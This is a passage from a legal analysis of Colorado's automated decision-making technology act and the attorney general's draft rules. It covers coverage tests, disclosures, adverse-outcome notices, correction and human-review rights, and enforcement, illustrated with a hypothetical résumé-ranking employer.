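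Standard 2 focused on the quality of the human review. The decision-maker needed the authority to decide, enough knowledge of the subject, and to have examined substantial information other than the output. The decision also had to be consistent with that information. A recruiter could look at the score first and still rebut the presumption. The October draft kept this approach and, according to Crenshaw, also accepted consistently applied cut-offs and other evidence from the time of the decision.

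Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* that the department adopted its rules on 19 November, though they are not yet final. The presumption is now in Rule 6.2 and seems to be wider. In the wording that Staney quotes, it applies when a tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". That wording does not require the output to match the decision, but a business can now use a mismatch as evidence to rebut the presumption. Under the rules, it also matters whether the decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for an independent review.

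Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. If a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at their AI scores, the presumption arises because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the work sample reviews and interviews. If the manager instead hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

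### The US Chamber's objection

Crenshaw argued that the October presumption "conflates correlation with causation" because it would apply even if a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the software on independent grounds. He said this penalised accurate tools and ignored the statute's requirement that an output affect the outcome. He also thought it would discourage companies from using human reviewers.

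He is right that agreement is weak evidence of influence. If a recruiter and a tool independently assess applicants, each with 90% accuracy, their decisions will still match about 82% of the time, and more often if both are more accurate.

But the presumption only settles who has to produce the evidence, and the employer has that evidence. The rebuttal protects the careful reviewer in Crenshaw's example, so human review keeps its value under the draft as long as it is real. The objection has more force for a small employer whose recruiter reads every résumé properly but keeps no notes, because that employer may be unable to prove what happened. The consequences of failing to rebut the presumption are fairly limited, since it decides whether the act's duties apply, not whether anyone discriminated.

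The department no longer requires a reviewer's decision to match the software's for the presumption to apply. This addresses the Chamber's complaint that the presumption singled out reviewers who agree with the software, but the presumption now seems to apply to those who disagree as well, which the Chamber is unlikely to welcome.

Consumer groups thought the draft was too weak. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments in October. At the public hearing, according to EPIC, its representative Kara Williams said that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". She was speaking about the draft in general, but Standard 2 gives some grounds for her concern. A recruiter who sees a low score before opening a résumé may read the résumé less generously without noticing. The employer could then show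 that the recruiter had the time, knowledge and authority for an independent review, even though the score had influenced the result. Standard 1 would have guarded against this better, because its first example of rebuttal evidence was a judgement recorded before the output was available.

### California's narrower test

California's regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but they cover fewer systems. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover a tool only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business acts on the output without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager in Colorado's Rule 6.3 would probably meet this test, so the tool would fall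 outside California's rules without the employer having to rebut a presumption, as it must in Colorado. California also exempts businesses below certain thresholds, one of which is annual revenue of about $28 million, and does not cover insurance or government benefits. Colorado has no size threshold and includes non-profits. However, the two states differ less than CCIA suggested in July, because Standard 2 uses much the same criteria as California's test for human involvement. The employer that interviews only the top 20 would probably be covered in both states if it were large enough, since nobody reviewed the other 180 applicants.

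### Exempt sectors

Insurers have the simplest exemption, which works much as it did in the 2024 Act. An insurer or affiliate subject to the state's existing rules on insurers' algorithms, in section 10-3-1104.9, counts as complying with the ADMT Act in its insurance business. Any other insurer must give customers the act's disclosures about adverse decisions, and the act does not exempt it from a deployer's other duties.

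Most health-care organisations are exempt too. The exemption applies to "covered entities" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals, doctors and health plans. It also applies to contractors that HIPAA calls business associates, for services they provide to a covered entity. A health-care provider must operate from a location in Colorado to qualify, so a telehealth practice based in another state would not be exempt. In health care, the law therefore applies mainly to out-of-state providers and the few that HIPAA does not cover, such as some clinics that never bill insurers electronically.

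Exempt health-care organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must provide more detail if they use covered ADMT to decide who qualifies for financial assistance.

The law also exempts medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees, and drug and device research under its supervision. The exemptions for health care and devices do not apply to section 6-1-1707, which allocates fault between developers and deployers in discrimination cases.

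Insurers and health-care organisations are not exempt when they act as employers. A hospital that ranks applicants for a nursing job has the same duties as a shop that ranks applicants for a sales job. The act's exemption for FDA-regulated devices has no such limit, presumably because employers do not use medical devices to choose staff.

### Changing the résumé case

The law almost certainly covers the employer in the original example. The ranking decided which résumés the recruiter read, and the employer cannot show an independent review of the 180 résumés that nobody opened. The August draft contained a similar example, in which an employer used covered ADMT to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) advised employers to expect the law to cover any AI tool that ranks or scores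 people, whichever standard the department chose.

Small changes to the facts can produce a different answer:

| Change | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The tool only puts résumés into a standard layout | Not covered | A tool that only organises information for human review is not ADMT |
| The employer is hiring independent contractors | Not covered | There is no employer-employee relationship |
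| The tool only chooses who sees the job advert | Not covered | Advertising is not a consequential decision |
| The recruiter properly reviews all 200 résumés, and the employer can prove it | Probably not covered | The employer can rebut the presumption |
| The recruiter asks a general chatbot for the ranking | Probably covered | The recruiter intends to use the output in a hiring decision |
| The employer builds the ranking tool for its own use | Covered | The employer is not a developer under the act but is still a deployer |
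| The employer is a hospital or an insurer | Covered | The exemptions do not extend to employment |

An employer that relies on human review will need good records. Reading 200 résumés at three minutes each takes ten hours. If the software's log records that the recruiter opened all of them in 20 minutes, or six seconds each, the employer will struggle to show that the recruiter had enough time for an independent review.

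Whether the law covers a decision can also vary between applicants for the same job. Suppose the job requires a nursing licence, 50 of the 180 rejected applicants lack one, and the employer has a written policy of rejecting anyone without it. Under the October draft, consistently applied cut-offs counted as a rebuttal, so the employer could argue that the ranking made no difference to those 50. The employer would still have used covered ADMT to reject the other 130.

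The act requires a notice before a deployer uses covered ADMT, but an employer can only collect evidence of a recruiter's review during the review itself. An employer that skips the notice and later finds its evidence too weak to rebut the presumption has already broken the law. Giving the notice takes little effort, so many employers will probably do it even if they expect to be able to rebut the presumption.

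## What Colorado requires developers and deployers to disclose

The ADMT Act requires developers to give information to deployers. Deployers must in turn tell people that they use covered ADMT, and give a fuller explanation to anyone who suffers an adverse outcome, such as a rejected job application.

The act states these duties briefly and leaves much of the detail to the attorney general. Rule 6 of the Colorado Department of Law's August draft covered the notice given after a decision, and it became Rule 7 in October. The department may have changed some of the wording again before it adopted the rules in November.

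### What a developer must supply

Under section 6-1-1702 of the Colorado General Assembly's text, from 1 January 2027 a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of the system's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data, including personal data, that went into training it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which deployers should not use it;
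- instructions for using and monitoring the system and, where applicable, for human review; and
- any other information the deployer reasonably needs to write its own notices.

The August draft would make some of these documents more specific. A developer would have to say which types of consequential decision its system is and is not meant for. The company behind a résumé-ranking tool might say that employers can use it to choose whom to interview, but not whom to lay off. When describing the training data, a developer would have to say whether any of it was sensitive or biometric.

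The draft also says that a developer "should" explain, as appropriate, how to find the main factors behind an individual output. That is weaker than the "must" used in much of the rule, even though a deployer would struggle to explain a rejection without this information.

Developers must also tell deployers about material updates within a reasonable time. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to affect the system's intended use, or to affect its outputs or performance in a way that matters for that use. For example, a vendor must tell employers if it changes its résumé tool to give less weight to job titles, but not if it only changes the colour scheme. Public release notes are enough if the developer alerts each deployer directly when it publishes them.

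The August draft calls a company in the middle of a software supply chain a "midstream developer". An example is a company that builds a hiring application on another company's language model and sells the application to employers. A midstream developer would have to make reasonable efforts to obtain the other company's documents, and then pass them on.

### When a developer owes nothing

A developer must provide these documents only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system, or contracted for its use, to materially influence consequential decisions. A company that offers a general-purpose chatbot and forbids customers to use it for hiring would normally not have to provide them to an employer that ignores the ban. The employer probably still counts as a deployer, so it would have to explain the chatbot's ranking of applicants without the documents. It could ask the chatbot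 to explain the ranking, but the answer might not reflect what produced it, and the August draft requires an accurate explanation.

The duty also does not apply to:

- a business that builds a system for its own internal use;
- a researcher whose system plays no part in real consequential decisions;
- a company that makes a component without actually knowing that it is part of a covered system; or
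- an earlier developer, if an unaffiliated company modifies the system in a way that changes its intended use.

In the last case, the company that made the change will usually become the developer.

### The notice before a decision

Before a deployer uses covered ADMT in a consequential decision, it must give the person a clear and conspicuous notice. In the notice, the deployer must state that it uses such technology and explain how to get more information. It does not have to name the software or describe the data.

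Section 6-1-1704 expressly allows a deployer to post a prominent public notice where it deals with consumers, such as a link or a sign close to the transaction, instead of contacting each person. The same text works for everyone because it contains nothing about any individual. An employer could put two sentences beside the "apply" button on its website. A paragraph deep in the privacy policy probably would not be prominent enough, and a notice on the employer's own site might not reach people who apply through a job board.

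Consumer groups asked for much more in July, before the department published its draft. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) proposed that the notice describe the weight given to different personal characteristics, the data used to train the system and the deployer's procedures for testing it. It also proposed that public notices meet the same standards as individual ones. The attorney general had little room to agree to the longer list because the statute requires only two pieces of information at this stage. The August draft instead focused on presentation. It would require notices to use plain language, work on a phone, be accessible to people with disabilities and be available in the languages the business normally uses with its customers.

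Zweifel-Keegan compares Colorado's notice with California's, which must include more detail. California's notice covers the categories of personal information that affect the output, the role of any human, and how the business would decide if the person opted out. Californians need these details early because some of them can opt out. The ADMT Act creates no such right, so a Colorado applicant who objects to the software may have little choice but to not apply.

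### The notice after an adverse outcome

An adverse outcome is a decision that denies, ends or materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service. An offer also counts if its terms are so much worse than those offered to similar people that they reduce the person's access. EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay wanted the test to depend on what the affected person perceives as adverse. That would be hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires a reduction to be material and a comparison with the terms other people received.

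The deployer has 30 days from the decision to provide:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part that the covered ADMT played in it;
- instructions and a simple process for requesting the system's name, version number and developer, and the "types, categories, and sources" of the personal data used; and
- an explanation of the person's rights to correct wrong data and ask for human review.

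The statute does not say that the deployer must give reasons, which the 2024 Act would have required. The Colorado Department of Law restored this requirement in its August draft. Deployers would have to state the principal reasons "with specificity", so an employer could not simply say that an applicant failed to meet its internal standards. A reference to the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. Some decisions would require further details:

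| If the decision involved | The notice would also have to give |
|---|---|
| A human reviewer | The reviewer's role |
| An inference about the person | The inference and the personal data behind it |
| A score | The person's score and the personal data behind it |
| An automatic ground for refusal | That ground, such as a credit score of 580 |
| Incomplete information | What else the deployer or the system would need |
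| A cut to an existing benefit | The date on which the cut takes effect |

A business could argue that the attorney general has exceeded his authority, because the act lets him "clarify and implement" the disclosure requirements but not add to them. He could reply that a deployer cannot properly describe the software's role in a rejection without saying what counted against the applicant. The act also calls for rules that give people "meaningful and understandable information", which supports his position.

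The trade group NetChoice argued that disclosure standards should "explain decisions, not expose systems". The requirement to give reasons seems consistent with that. Disclosing scores comes closer to exposing a system, though a single person's score reveals little about how the system works.

The August draft would also require deployers to send the notice in writing by two methods, such as email and post, if they can. People could request the further information at any time of day. Deployers would have to provide it immediately online or by a toll-free number, or within ten business days if asked by email or post.

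### Naming the sources of personal data

The most disputed part of Rule 7 is about where a system's data came from. The August draft required deployers to name every source, including data brokers, courts, social media companies, schools and former employers. If a broker obtained the data from someone else, the deployer would have to name both. The October draft kept the duty to name sources and, according to Crenshaw, also presumed that a deployer knows the sources its vendor uses on its behalf and any sources further back in the chain.

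Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted deployers to disclose only categories of sources, such as "public records" or "consumer reporting agencies". He pointed out that the act refers to "types, categories, and sources" of data, and argued that a duty to disclose categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. He also said that businesses with many vendors might find it impossible to trace each source, and that disclosing each one could expose trade secrets or help fraudsters.

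The argument from the statute's wording is weak because "categories" describes the data, not the sources. An applicant who learns that information came from a particular court still doesn't know whether it was a conviction, an eviction or a divorce, so the category is useful even when the deployer names the source. Crenshaw is right that the word "sources" doesn't settle how specific a deployer must be, and he notes that Colorado's privacy law uses categories. But the attorney general probably has enough authority to require deployers to name their sources, because legislators expressly allowed him to clarify what deployers must disclose about "types, sources, or categories".

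The act already lets businesses withhold trade secrets and any information that would compromise a fraud-prevention or cybersecurity programme required by law, so the concern about secrets is also less serious than it sounds.

In July, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay urged the department to be "as prescriptive as possible" about the data in these notices, arguing that people cannot decide whether to correct their data without knowing what data the deployer used. The groups did not specifically ask for sources' names, but the same reasoning supports including them. If a broker supplies a false employment history and the applicant learns only that it came from "a data broker", she may be able to correct the employer's copy, but the broker could send the same error to the next employer.

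The Chamber has a better case against the presumption. Under the statute, a deployer must provide details of the system and its data only "to the extent" that it receives the information it needs from the developer. Presuming that a small employer knows where its vendor's broker buys data seems to weaken that limit. As a fallback, Crenshaw proposed that deployers identify only the source that supplied them directly. This would be easier for businesses and would give the applicant somewhere to start, though she might have to trace the error through several companies herself.

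### Credit and education notices

The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to send a notice when they refuse credit. A lender in Colorado does not need to send a second notice if the federal one also meets the ADMT Act's requirements. The lender can add a brief statement to the federal notice saying that covered ADMT influenced the decision and explaining how to get more information and exercise the person's rights. But if a bank uses covered ADMT to send a credit card debt to collections and does not send a federal notice, the August draft requires it to send a full Colorado notice.

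The draft treats notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act the same way. Employers must send these notices when they reject someone because of a background report. In one example, an employer that sends them to 77 unsuccessful candidates only has to add the instructions for getting more information and the explanation of rights.

This could leave a gap, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not require employers to give their reasons. An applicant rejected partly because of a background report might therefore learn less than one rejected because of a résumé alone. The exception is also hard to find in the statute, which mentions only creditors and requires the federal notice to meet all of Colorado's requirements.

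Schools and colleges subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law on student records, can send notices through the channels they already use for those records. Depending on the student's age and stage of education, the notice may go to a parent instead. The August draft does not reduce what these notices must contain. A student who receives a half-tuition scholarship instead of a full one would still learn that the main reasons were, for example, her income, bank statements and school grades.

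### A rejection on 1 March 2027

Suppose the employer in the résumé case chooses its top 20 applicants on 1 March 2027 and rejects the other 180. It must send 180 notices by 31 March. The period starts when the employer decides, so the employer cannot gain time by waiting to tell the applicants. Under the August draft, a notice is on time if the employer emails or mails it by that date, even if a letter arrives in April.

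One of the 180 applied for a job as an accounts assistant and received a score of 61 out of 100. If the final rules follow the August draft, her notice might say:

| Part of the notice | Possible wording | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | "We did not select you for an interview for the job of accounts assistant." | Act |
| Role of the software and staff | "Software scored all 200 applications. Our recruiter read the 20 with the highest scores and did not read yours." | Act for the software; draft for the staff |
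| Reasons | "You scored 61 out of 100. The main reasons were that your résumé showed one year of bookkeeping and no accounting qualification." | Draft |
| More information | "Use this link to find out the software's name, version and developer, what personal data it used and where the data came from." | Act |
| Rights | "You can ask to see your personal data and correct mistakes in it. You can also ask for a person to review our decision, where this is commercially reasonable." | Act |

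Few employers will like telling an applicant that nobody read her résumé. But without that disclosure, she might assume that the recruiter had agreed with the software and see less reason to ask for a review.

The notice also lets her check for errors. If she has three years of bookkeeping experience and the software counted only one, she knows to challenge that.

The employer must keep records that show its compliance until at least 1 March 2030, three years after the decision. These could include the notice and the version of the software that produced the score. Developers must also keep records for three years, but the period starts when each record is created. If the vendor created a document on 1 January 2027, it could discard it two months before the employer's period ends, so the employer should keep a copy.

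### When the developer withholds information

Suppose the tool also uses job histories from a data broker, which don't count as a background report under federal law, and the vendor refuses to name the broker because it considers the name a trade secret. The vendor must tell the employer that it is withholding something. Under the August draft, it would also have to cite its legal authority and provide a substitute that satisfies the act without revealing the secret, perhaps a description of the data and the type of company that sold it.

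The employer can pass this description on to the applicant. The statute does not require the employer to supply details it never received about the data, although the October presumption could force it to prove that it did not know the broker's name. If the employer knows the name and withholds it as a trade secret, it must tell the applicant so. The act is less clear about whether the employer must mention a gap in what the vendor told it.

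The employer is in a worse position if the vendor will not explain why the applicant scored 61. The statute allows for missing information about details such as the software's version and data sources, but not about the decision and the software's role in it. Under the August draft, a deployer that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons breaks the law, even if it has asked the vendor for them. Fisher Phillips concluded that employers will not be able to use a tool for Colorado employment decisions if the vendor cannot produce the reasons behind an individual output. An employer would be wise to ask for a sample explanation before buying the software, since 30 days may be too short to negotiate one after rejecting an applicant.

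## Correction and human review after an adverse decision in Colorado

The rejected applicant for the accounts assistant's job has three years of bookkeeping experience. She kept books for a year, took nine months off to care for her father, and then kept books for two more years. The software treated the gap as the end of her bookkeeping and recorded only one year of experience. She learns this from the notice the employer must send within 30 days of its decision.

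Section 6-1-1705 of the ADMT Act gives people two rights, but only after an adverse decision. They can obtain the personal data used in the decision and have mistakes corrected. They can also ask for a human to review and reconsider the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An applicant who got an interview, for example, could not use either right to check her file.

The Colorado Department of Law covered both rights in Rule 7 of its August draft. That rule became Rule 8 in October and may have changed again before the department adopted it in November.

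### Correcting personal data

The act requires the deployer to provide instructions for requesting personal data and for correcting anything "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate". The process must be consistent with Colorado's existing privacy law. That law excludes job applicants and employees from its definition of a consumer, but legislators lifted this exclusion for corrections made under the ADMT Act.

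Businesses cannot refuse a correction merely because it would be commercially unreasonable, since the law's text applies that limit only to human review. In July, SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms, asked the state to confirm this reading.

Colorado's act excludes four kinds of information from correction: opinions, predictions, scores and "protected evaluations". A former manager's description of a job applicant as disorganised is an opinion. An estimate that she will leave within a year is a prediction, and her 61 out of 100 is a score. The act does not define "protected evaluations", but a confidential reference might be one.

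The record of one year's bookkeeping is a factual error, so she should be able to correct it. The employer might argue that her résumé was accurate and that the software only misread it. This argument seems weak, because "one year" is a factual statement about her that the employer used to reject her.

She would have a harder case if the software had recorded the gap correctly and marked her down for it, because nothing in her file would be false. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on the October draft, distinguishes correcting data from challenging an inference drawn from it. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill gives the example of an applicant whose record shows four months of experience when the employer requires twelve. The applicant could dispute the four months, how the employer applied the requirement, or the conclusion it drew. Only the first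 is clearly a correction, so an applicant in Colorado would need human review for the other two.

Under the August draft, an employer could ask an applicant for documents, such as payslips, if it needed them to decide whether a correction was accurate, but it would have to explain why. If the wrong information had come from someone else, such as a data broker, and the employer had no documents to support it, the applicant's own statement would be enough. The employer could not charge her for proving her identity or make her open a new account.

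The employer would then have to repeat the decision with the correct data and tell her the result. Suppose the applicant in twentieth place scored 78. If the correction raises her score from 61 to 74, she is still outside the top 20, perhaps because she has no accounting qualification. If it raises her score to 82, she would have got an interview without the software's error.

### Access to scores and inferences

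An applicant cannot correct her score, but both drafts let her see it. The October version of Rule 8.3 classified a system's final rank, score, prediction or other inference as personal data that a deployer must provide on request. The August draft also required the deployer to provide all inputs about the applicant and explain any internal codes.

Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, wanted deployers to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. He argued that scores often come from proprietary models, and that people could use the scores to work out a model's logic and then commit fraud.

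The act's wording favours the department, because legislators would have had little reason to exempt scores from correction unless they thought scores could be personal data. But the Chamber's concern about secrecy deserves more weight here than for the notices, because the act's trade-secret exemption for deployers covers only the section on notices, and section 6-1-1705 has no equivalent. Someone who collected the inputs and scores of several hundred rejected applicants might be able to reconstruct a simple ranking formula. An explicit exception for trade secrets would deal with that risk better than hiding every applicant's score.

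### Data held by other companies

Sometimes the employer will not hold the data the applicant wants. In that case, Rules 8.3 and 8.4 of the October draft would require the deployer to give her, within 15 days, a list of every third party that possesses or controls the relevant data, the categories each one holds, and instructions for exercising her rights with each.

Crenshaw objected that deployers cannot trace every upstream vendor that quickly. He wanted deployers to name only their direct supplier, as with the notices. He also asked that they get 45 days, the limit that applies elsewhere in Rule 8.

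The shorter deadline makes sense for the applicant, who must still write to each company on the list once she receives it. An employer with one vendor should also be able to meet it easily. A bank that buys data from dozens of suppliers could struggle, especially if those suppliers refuse to name their own sources.

### What makes a human review meaningful

Section 6-1-1701(15) sets five conditions for a "meaningful human review".

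| Condition | What the act requires of the reviewer | In the résumé case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can approve, modify or override the decision | An assistant who can only pass on complaints does not qualify |
| Evidence | Considers relevant, available primary evidence | The reviewer reads the résumé itself |
| Training | Is trained to conduct the review | The employer has taught the reviewer how to assess applications and the tool's output |
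| Independence from the output | Does not default to it | The reviewer decides whether she deserved an interview, whatever her score |
| Information | Can understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of inputs and principal factors | The reviewer knows that the tool counts years of experience and has trouble with gaps |

The last condition does not require the vendor to disclose source code, model weights or other trade secrets. The employer will still depend on the vendor for much of this information. If the vendor has never explained how the tool treats gaps, the reviewer may not realise that the applicant's case is a known type of error.

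In his October comments, Crenshaw wrongly claimed that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. He left out the requirements on evidence and information and the ban on defaulting to the output. A trained manager with full authority who glanced at the 61 and confirmed the rejection would meet the Chamber's version of the test but not the act's.

Crenshaw's claim that the department's rule is more prescriptive than the statute is better supported. The August draft required that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. Senior managers could not steer the reviewer, and the employer would have to protect the reviewer from retaliation. The more serious the decision, the better the reviewer would need to understand the subject.

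Some of these demands explain terms already in the act. A reviewer who fears punishment for disagreeing does not have much authority to override, and one who knows nothing about bookkeeping cannot properly consider evidence of it. The rule on who may conduct the review has less basis in the act's text, which says only that the deployer designates the reviewer. The department can argue that people are unlikely to reconsider their own decisions fairly, but a court might see the rule as a new requirement.

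The August draft also banned ADMT from assisting in the review. This is hard to reconcile with another part of the same rule, which allows a review to include correcting software that malfunctioned and running the decision again. The applicant's case could qualify, since the draft lists transcription errors among the possible malfunctions. Presumably the software could produce a new score, but a person would have to decide what to do with it.

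In one of the draft's examples, a shop's software refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. The draft says the reviewer doesn't need to examine the underlying evidence. Such a review seems to be less than the act requires, because the reviewer never considers whether the credit score was right or whether the customer's circumstances justified an exception.

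### When a business can refuse a review

The Colorado Department of Law (2026) describes human review as available "in certain situations". The August draft listed seven factors for deciding whether a review is commercially reasonable:

- the type of review required;
- the magnitude of the harm;
- whether the outcome is reversible;
- the value of reviewing the available evidence;
- the deployer's size and capacity;
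- the marginal cost and technical feasibility; and
- the availability of qualified reviewers.

No factor is decisive, and the deployer has to prove with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. If the outcome is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The draft gives the example of a tenant whose landlord refuses to renew the lease because of recorded rule violations, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The landlord could refuse a review only by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible or could not change the outcome.

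Missing one job interview probably would not trigger this presumption, so the outcome of the applicant's request would depend on the seven factors. Checking her dates against her résumé takes little effort and could change the result, so a refusal would be hard to justify.

In September SIFMA (2026) asked for permission to refuse reviews of "certain high-volume decisions", such as rejected job and credit card applications, if the notice clearly stated the criteria behind the rejection. In July CCIA, another industry group, had warned that review requests about routine matters would overwhelm companies. Unlike SIFMA, it classed hiring rejections as high-impact decisions that deserved companies' attention. CCIA also referred to a 30-day deadline for responding to review requests, but the act's 30-day deadline is for the notice, not for those responses.

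SIFMA's proposal would remove the right from the people with the most reason to use it. An employer with 200 applicants is more likely to let software reject people whose résumés nobody has read. The employer's workload depends on how many people ask for a review, which could be far fewer than the number rejected. If each review takes half an hour, 180 requests would take 90 hours, but 18 would take nine. An employer that received 180 requests could use that number as evidence under the draft's test, without a general exemption.

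California's regulations contain an exception for hiring. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses there must normally let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. They do not have to do this for a tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, if it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The résumé tool might qualify. If it does, an applicant in California would have less access to human review than one in Colorado.

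### Whether reviewers correct software or defer to it

The ban on defaulting to the output is probably the hardest of the five conditions to enforce, because a reviewer can defer without noticing. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations from résumés of controlled quality, with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with a system that had no racial preference, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants favoured the same candidates up to 90% of the time. Some participants followed biased recommendations even when they thought them poor or unimportant.

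These were first decisions. A reviewer who receives a complaint is in a better position because the applicant can give them something specific to check, such as that the software missed two of her three years.

An older study of real decisions is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, examined a child-maltreatment hotline whose software had displayed some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. But they also hear the caller's account, so they do not have to rely on the score. Together, the two studies suggest that reviewers need their own evidence as well as authority and training. This supports the act's requirement for primary evidence, one of the conditions the Chamber left out.

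In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) argued that what matters is whether a person can override the software, "not whether they routinely do so". It was discussing which systems the act covers, but the same argument could be made about human reviews. Reviewers who rarely override the software are not necessarily deferring to it, since it may usually be right. But the act's standard for review depends on what the reviewer actually does, so the power to override does not by itself show that a review meets it.

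Consumer groups wanted strong rules partly for this reason. In July, EPIC, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay objected to exempting decisions from the act because of a human "rubber stamp". They also argued that the department should interpret the remaining rights broadly because legislators had already made large concessions to business. In October, EPIC called the draft rules "a positive step", despite its criticisms. Thornhill asked for records, made at the time, of what a human decision-maker actually considered.

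The August draft would have required the employer to record who conducted the review, when, and what evidence was available, and to justify the result in writing. Its reply to the applicant would have had to give reasons specific to her evidence instead of describing the software's general logic. These records would expose a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on a case. They would be less useful for detecting one who read the résumé carefully but was still influenced by the software's score, because the draft did not require reviewers to form a view before seeing the score.

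### How long the applicant waits

Suppose the employer sends its notice on the last permitted day and the applicant replies on 5 April, asking for her data, a correction and a review.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Source of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The employer rejects her | – |
| 31 March | Last day for the notice | Act |
| 5 April | She makes her requests | – |
| 15 April | The employer must confirm that it has received the request for review | August draft |
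| 20 April | The employer must list any third parties that hold the relevant data | October draft |
| 20 May | The employer must finish the review and respond on the correction | August draft |

The review could therefore end 80 days after the rejection, when someone else may already have the job. The consumer groups made a similar point in July when arguing against letting businesses "cure" violations.

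The August draft tried to prevent this by requiring deployers to suspend an adverse outcome during a correction or review "where possible". This is easy for the tenant, who can stay in the flat while the landlord reconsiders. In hiring, it might mean keeping a job open for weeks in case one of 180 people succeeds, and few employers would accept that this is possible. Neither the act nor the August draft specifies what an employer owes an applicant who wins her review after the post has been filled. The employer might offer her an interview for the next vacancy, or it could just send her a letter admitting the mistake.

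Employers can avoid much of the delay by sending notices on the day they reject people. The applicant could then have made her requests in the first week of March, perhaps before the employer had finished interviewing the other 20.

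## Enforcement and liability in Colorado

If the employer ignores her requests for a correction and a review, the applicant can complain, but only the attorney general can enforce the ADMT Act's duties. District attorneys normally also enforce Colorado's consumer-protection statute, but legislators excluded them from enforcing this act.

### The cure period

Under section 6-1-1706 of the Colorado General Assembly's text, the attorney general must decide, before suing, whether the business can still fix its violation. If it can, the attorney general must send a notice of violation and can sue only if the business fails to fix the violation within 60 days of receiving the notice.

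Suppose the employer misses the 31 March 2027 deadline for sending the 180 notices. One applicant complains, and the employer receives a notice of violation on 10 June. If it sends all 180 notices by 9 August, it will probably avoid a lawsuit, but the applicants might not learn about the software's role until more than five months after their rejection.

The attorney general could sue immediately over a violation that cannot be cured, such as when an employer has deleted the records of its decisions and cannot recreate them. The attorney general can also skip the cure period after showing that a business violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

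The act defines neither word. "Repeatedly" surely covers an employer that cures its violation in August and then omits the notices again in its next hiring round. It is less clear whether 180 missing notices, all caused by one oversight, count as repeated violations. If they do, the cure period would protect very few businesses, so a court might prefer a narrower reading. Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked the department to limit both words to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance". That limit would not settle the question of the 180 notices, because an oversight that affects every applicant is arguably systemic.

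If the state discovers further violations after suing, the court may reduce the penalty for any that the business fixes within 60 days of written notice.

The cure period expires on 1 January 2030, and from then on the attorney general can sue without warning. The act does not specify whether a business could still cure a 2029 violation that the state discovers in 2030.

### Penalties

The ADMT Act classes a violation as a deceptive trade practice, so the penalties come from the Colorado Consumer Protection Act rather than the ADMT Act itself. The maximum is $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older. Each consumer or transaction involved counts as a separate violation.

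For 180 missing notices, the maximum civil penalty is $3.6 million, or more if some of the applicants are over 60. A judge would probably order far less for a first offence. The attorney general can also ask for an injunction, for example to make the employer send the notices. Civil penalties go to the state's general fund, so the applicants would not receive any of the money.

### The state's capacity to enforce the act

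Legislators gave the Department of Law $46,190, on the assumption that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or about 16 hours a week, to police organisations of every size in seven areas of life. A single contested lawsuit against a large software company could easily take more time than that.

The department's existing consumer-protection staff can also work on these cases. Still, the figure suggests that legislators expected few lawsuits. The state may also struggle to find violations. Companies no longer have to report discrimination to the attorney general, and applicants who never receive a notice may not realise that software assessed them.

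The cure period could help the state's small staff get many businesses to comply, because writing to a business costs much less than suing it. But a business has less reason to comply early if it expects a letter first and can then fix the problem without paying anything. Until 2030, the main deterrent to waiting is the exception for knowing violations.

The attorney general must report to legislators on enforcement each January from 2028. The report must include the number of:

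- lawsuits filed, and the number completed;
- cure periods offered;
- cure periods that businesses failed to meet; and
- violations for which no cure was possible.

This duty is in the same subsection as the cure period, so it also expires on 1 January 2030. The act therefore requires only two reports, in 2028 and 2029. Legislators could use them to decide whether to extend the cure period, but the act requires no figures on how enforcement works without one.

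### How the attorney general wrote the rules

The act required the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on adverse-outcome notices, correction and human review. The timetable below comes mainly from the attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
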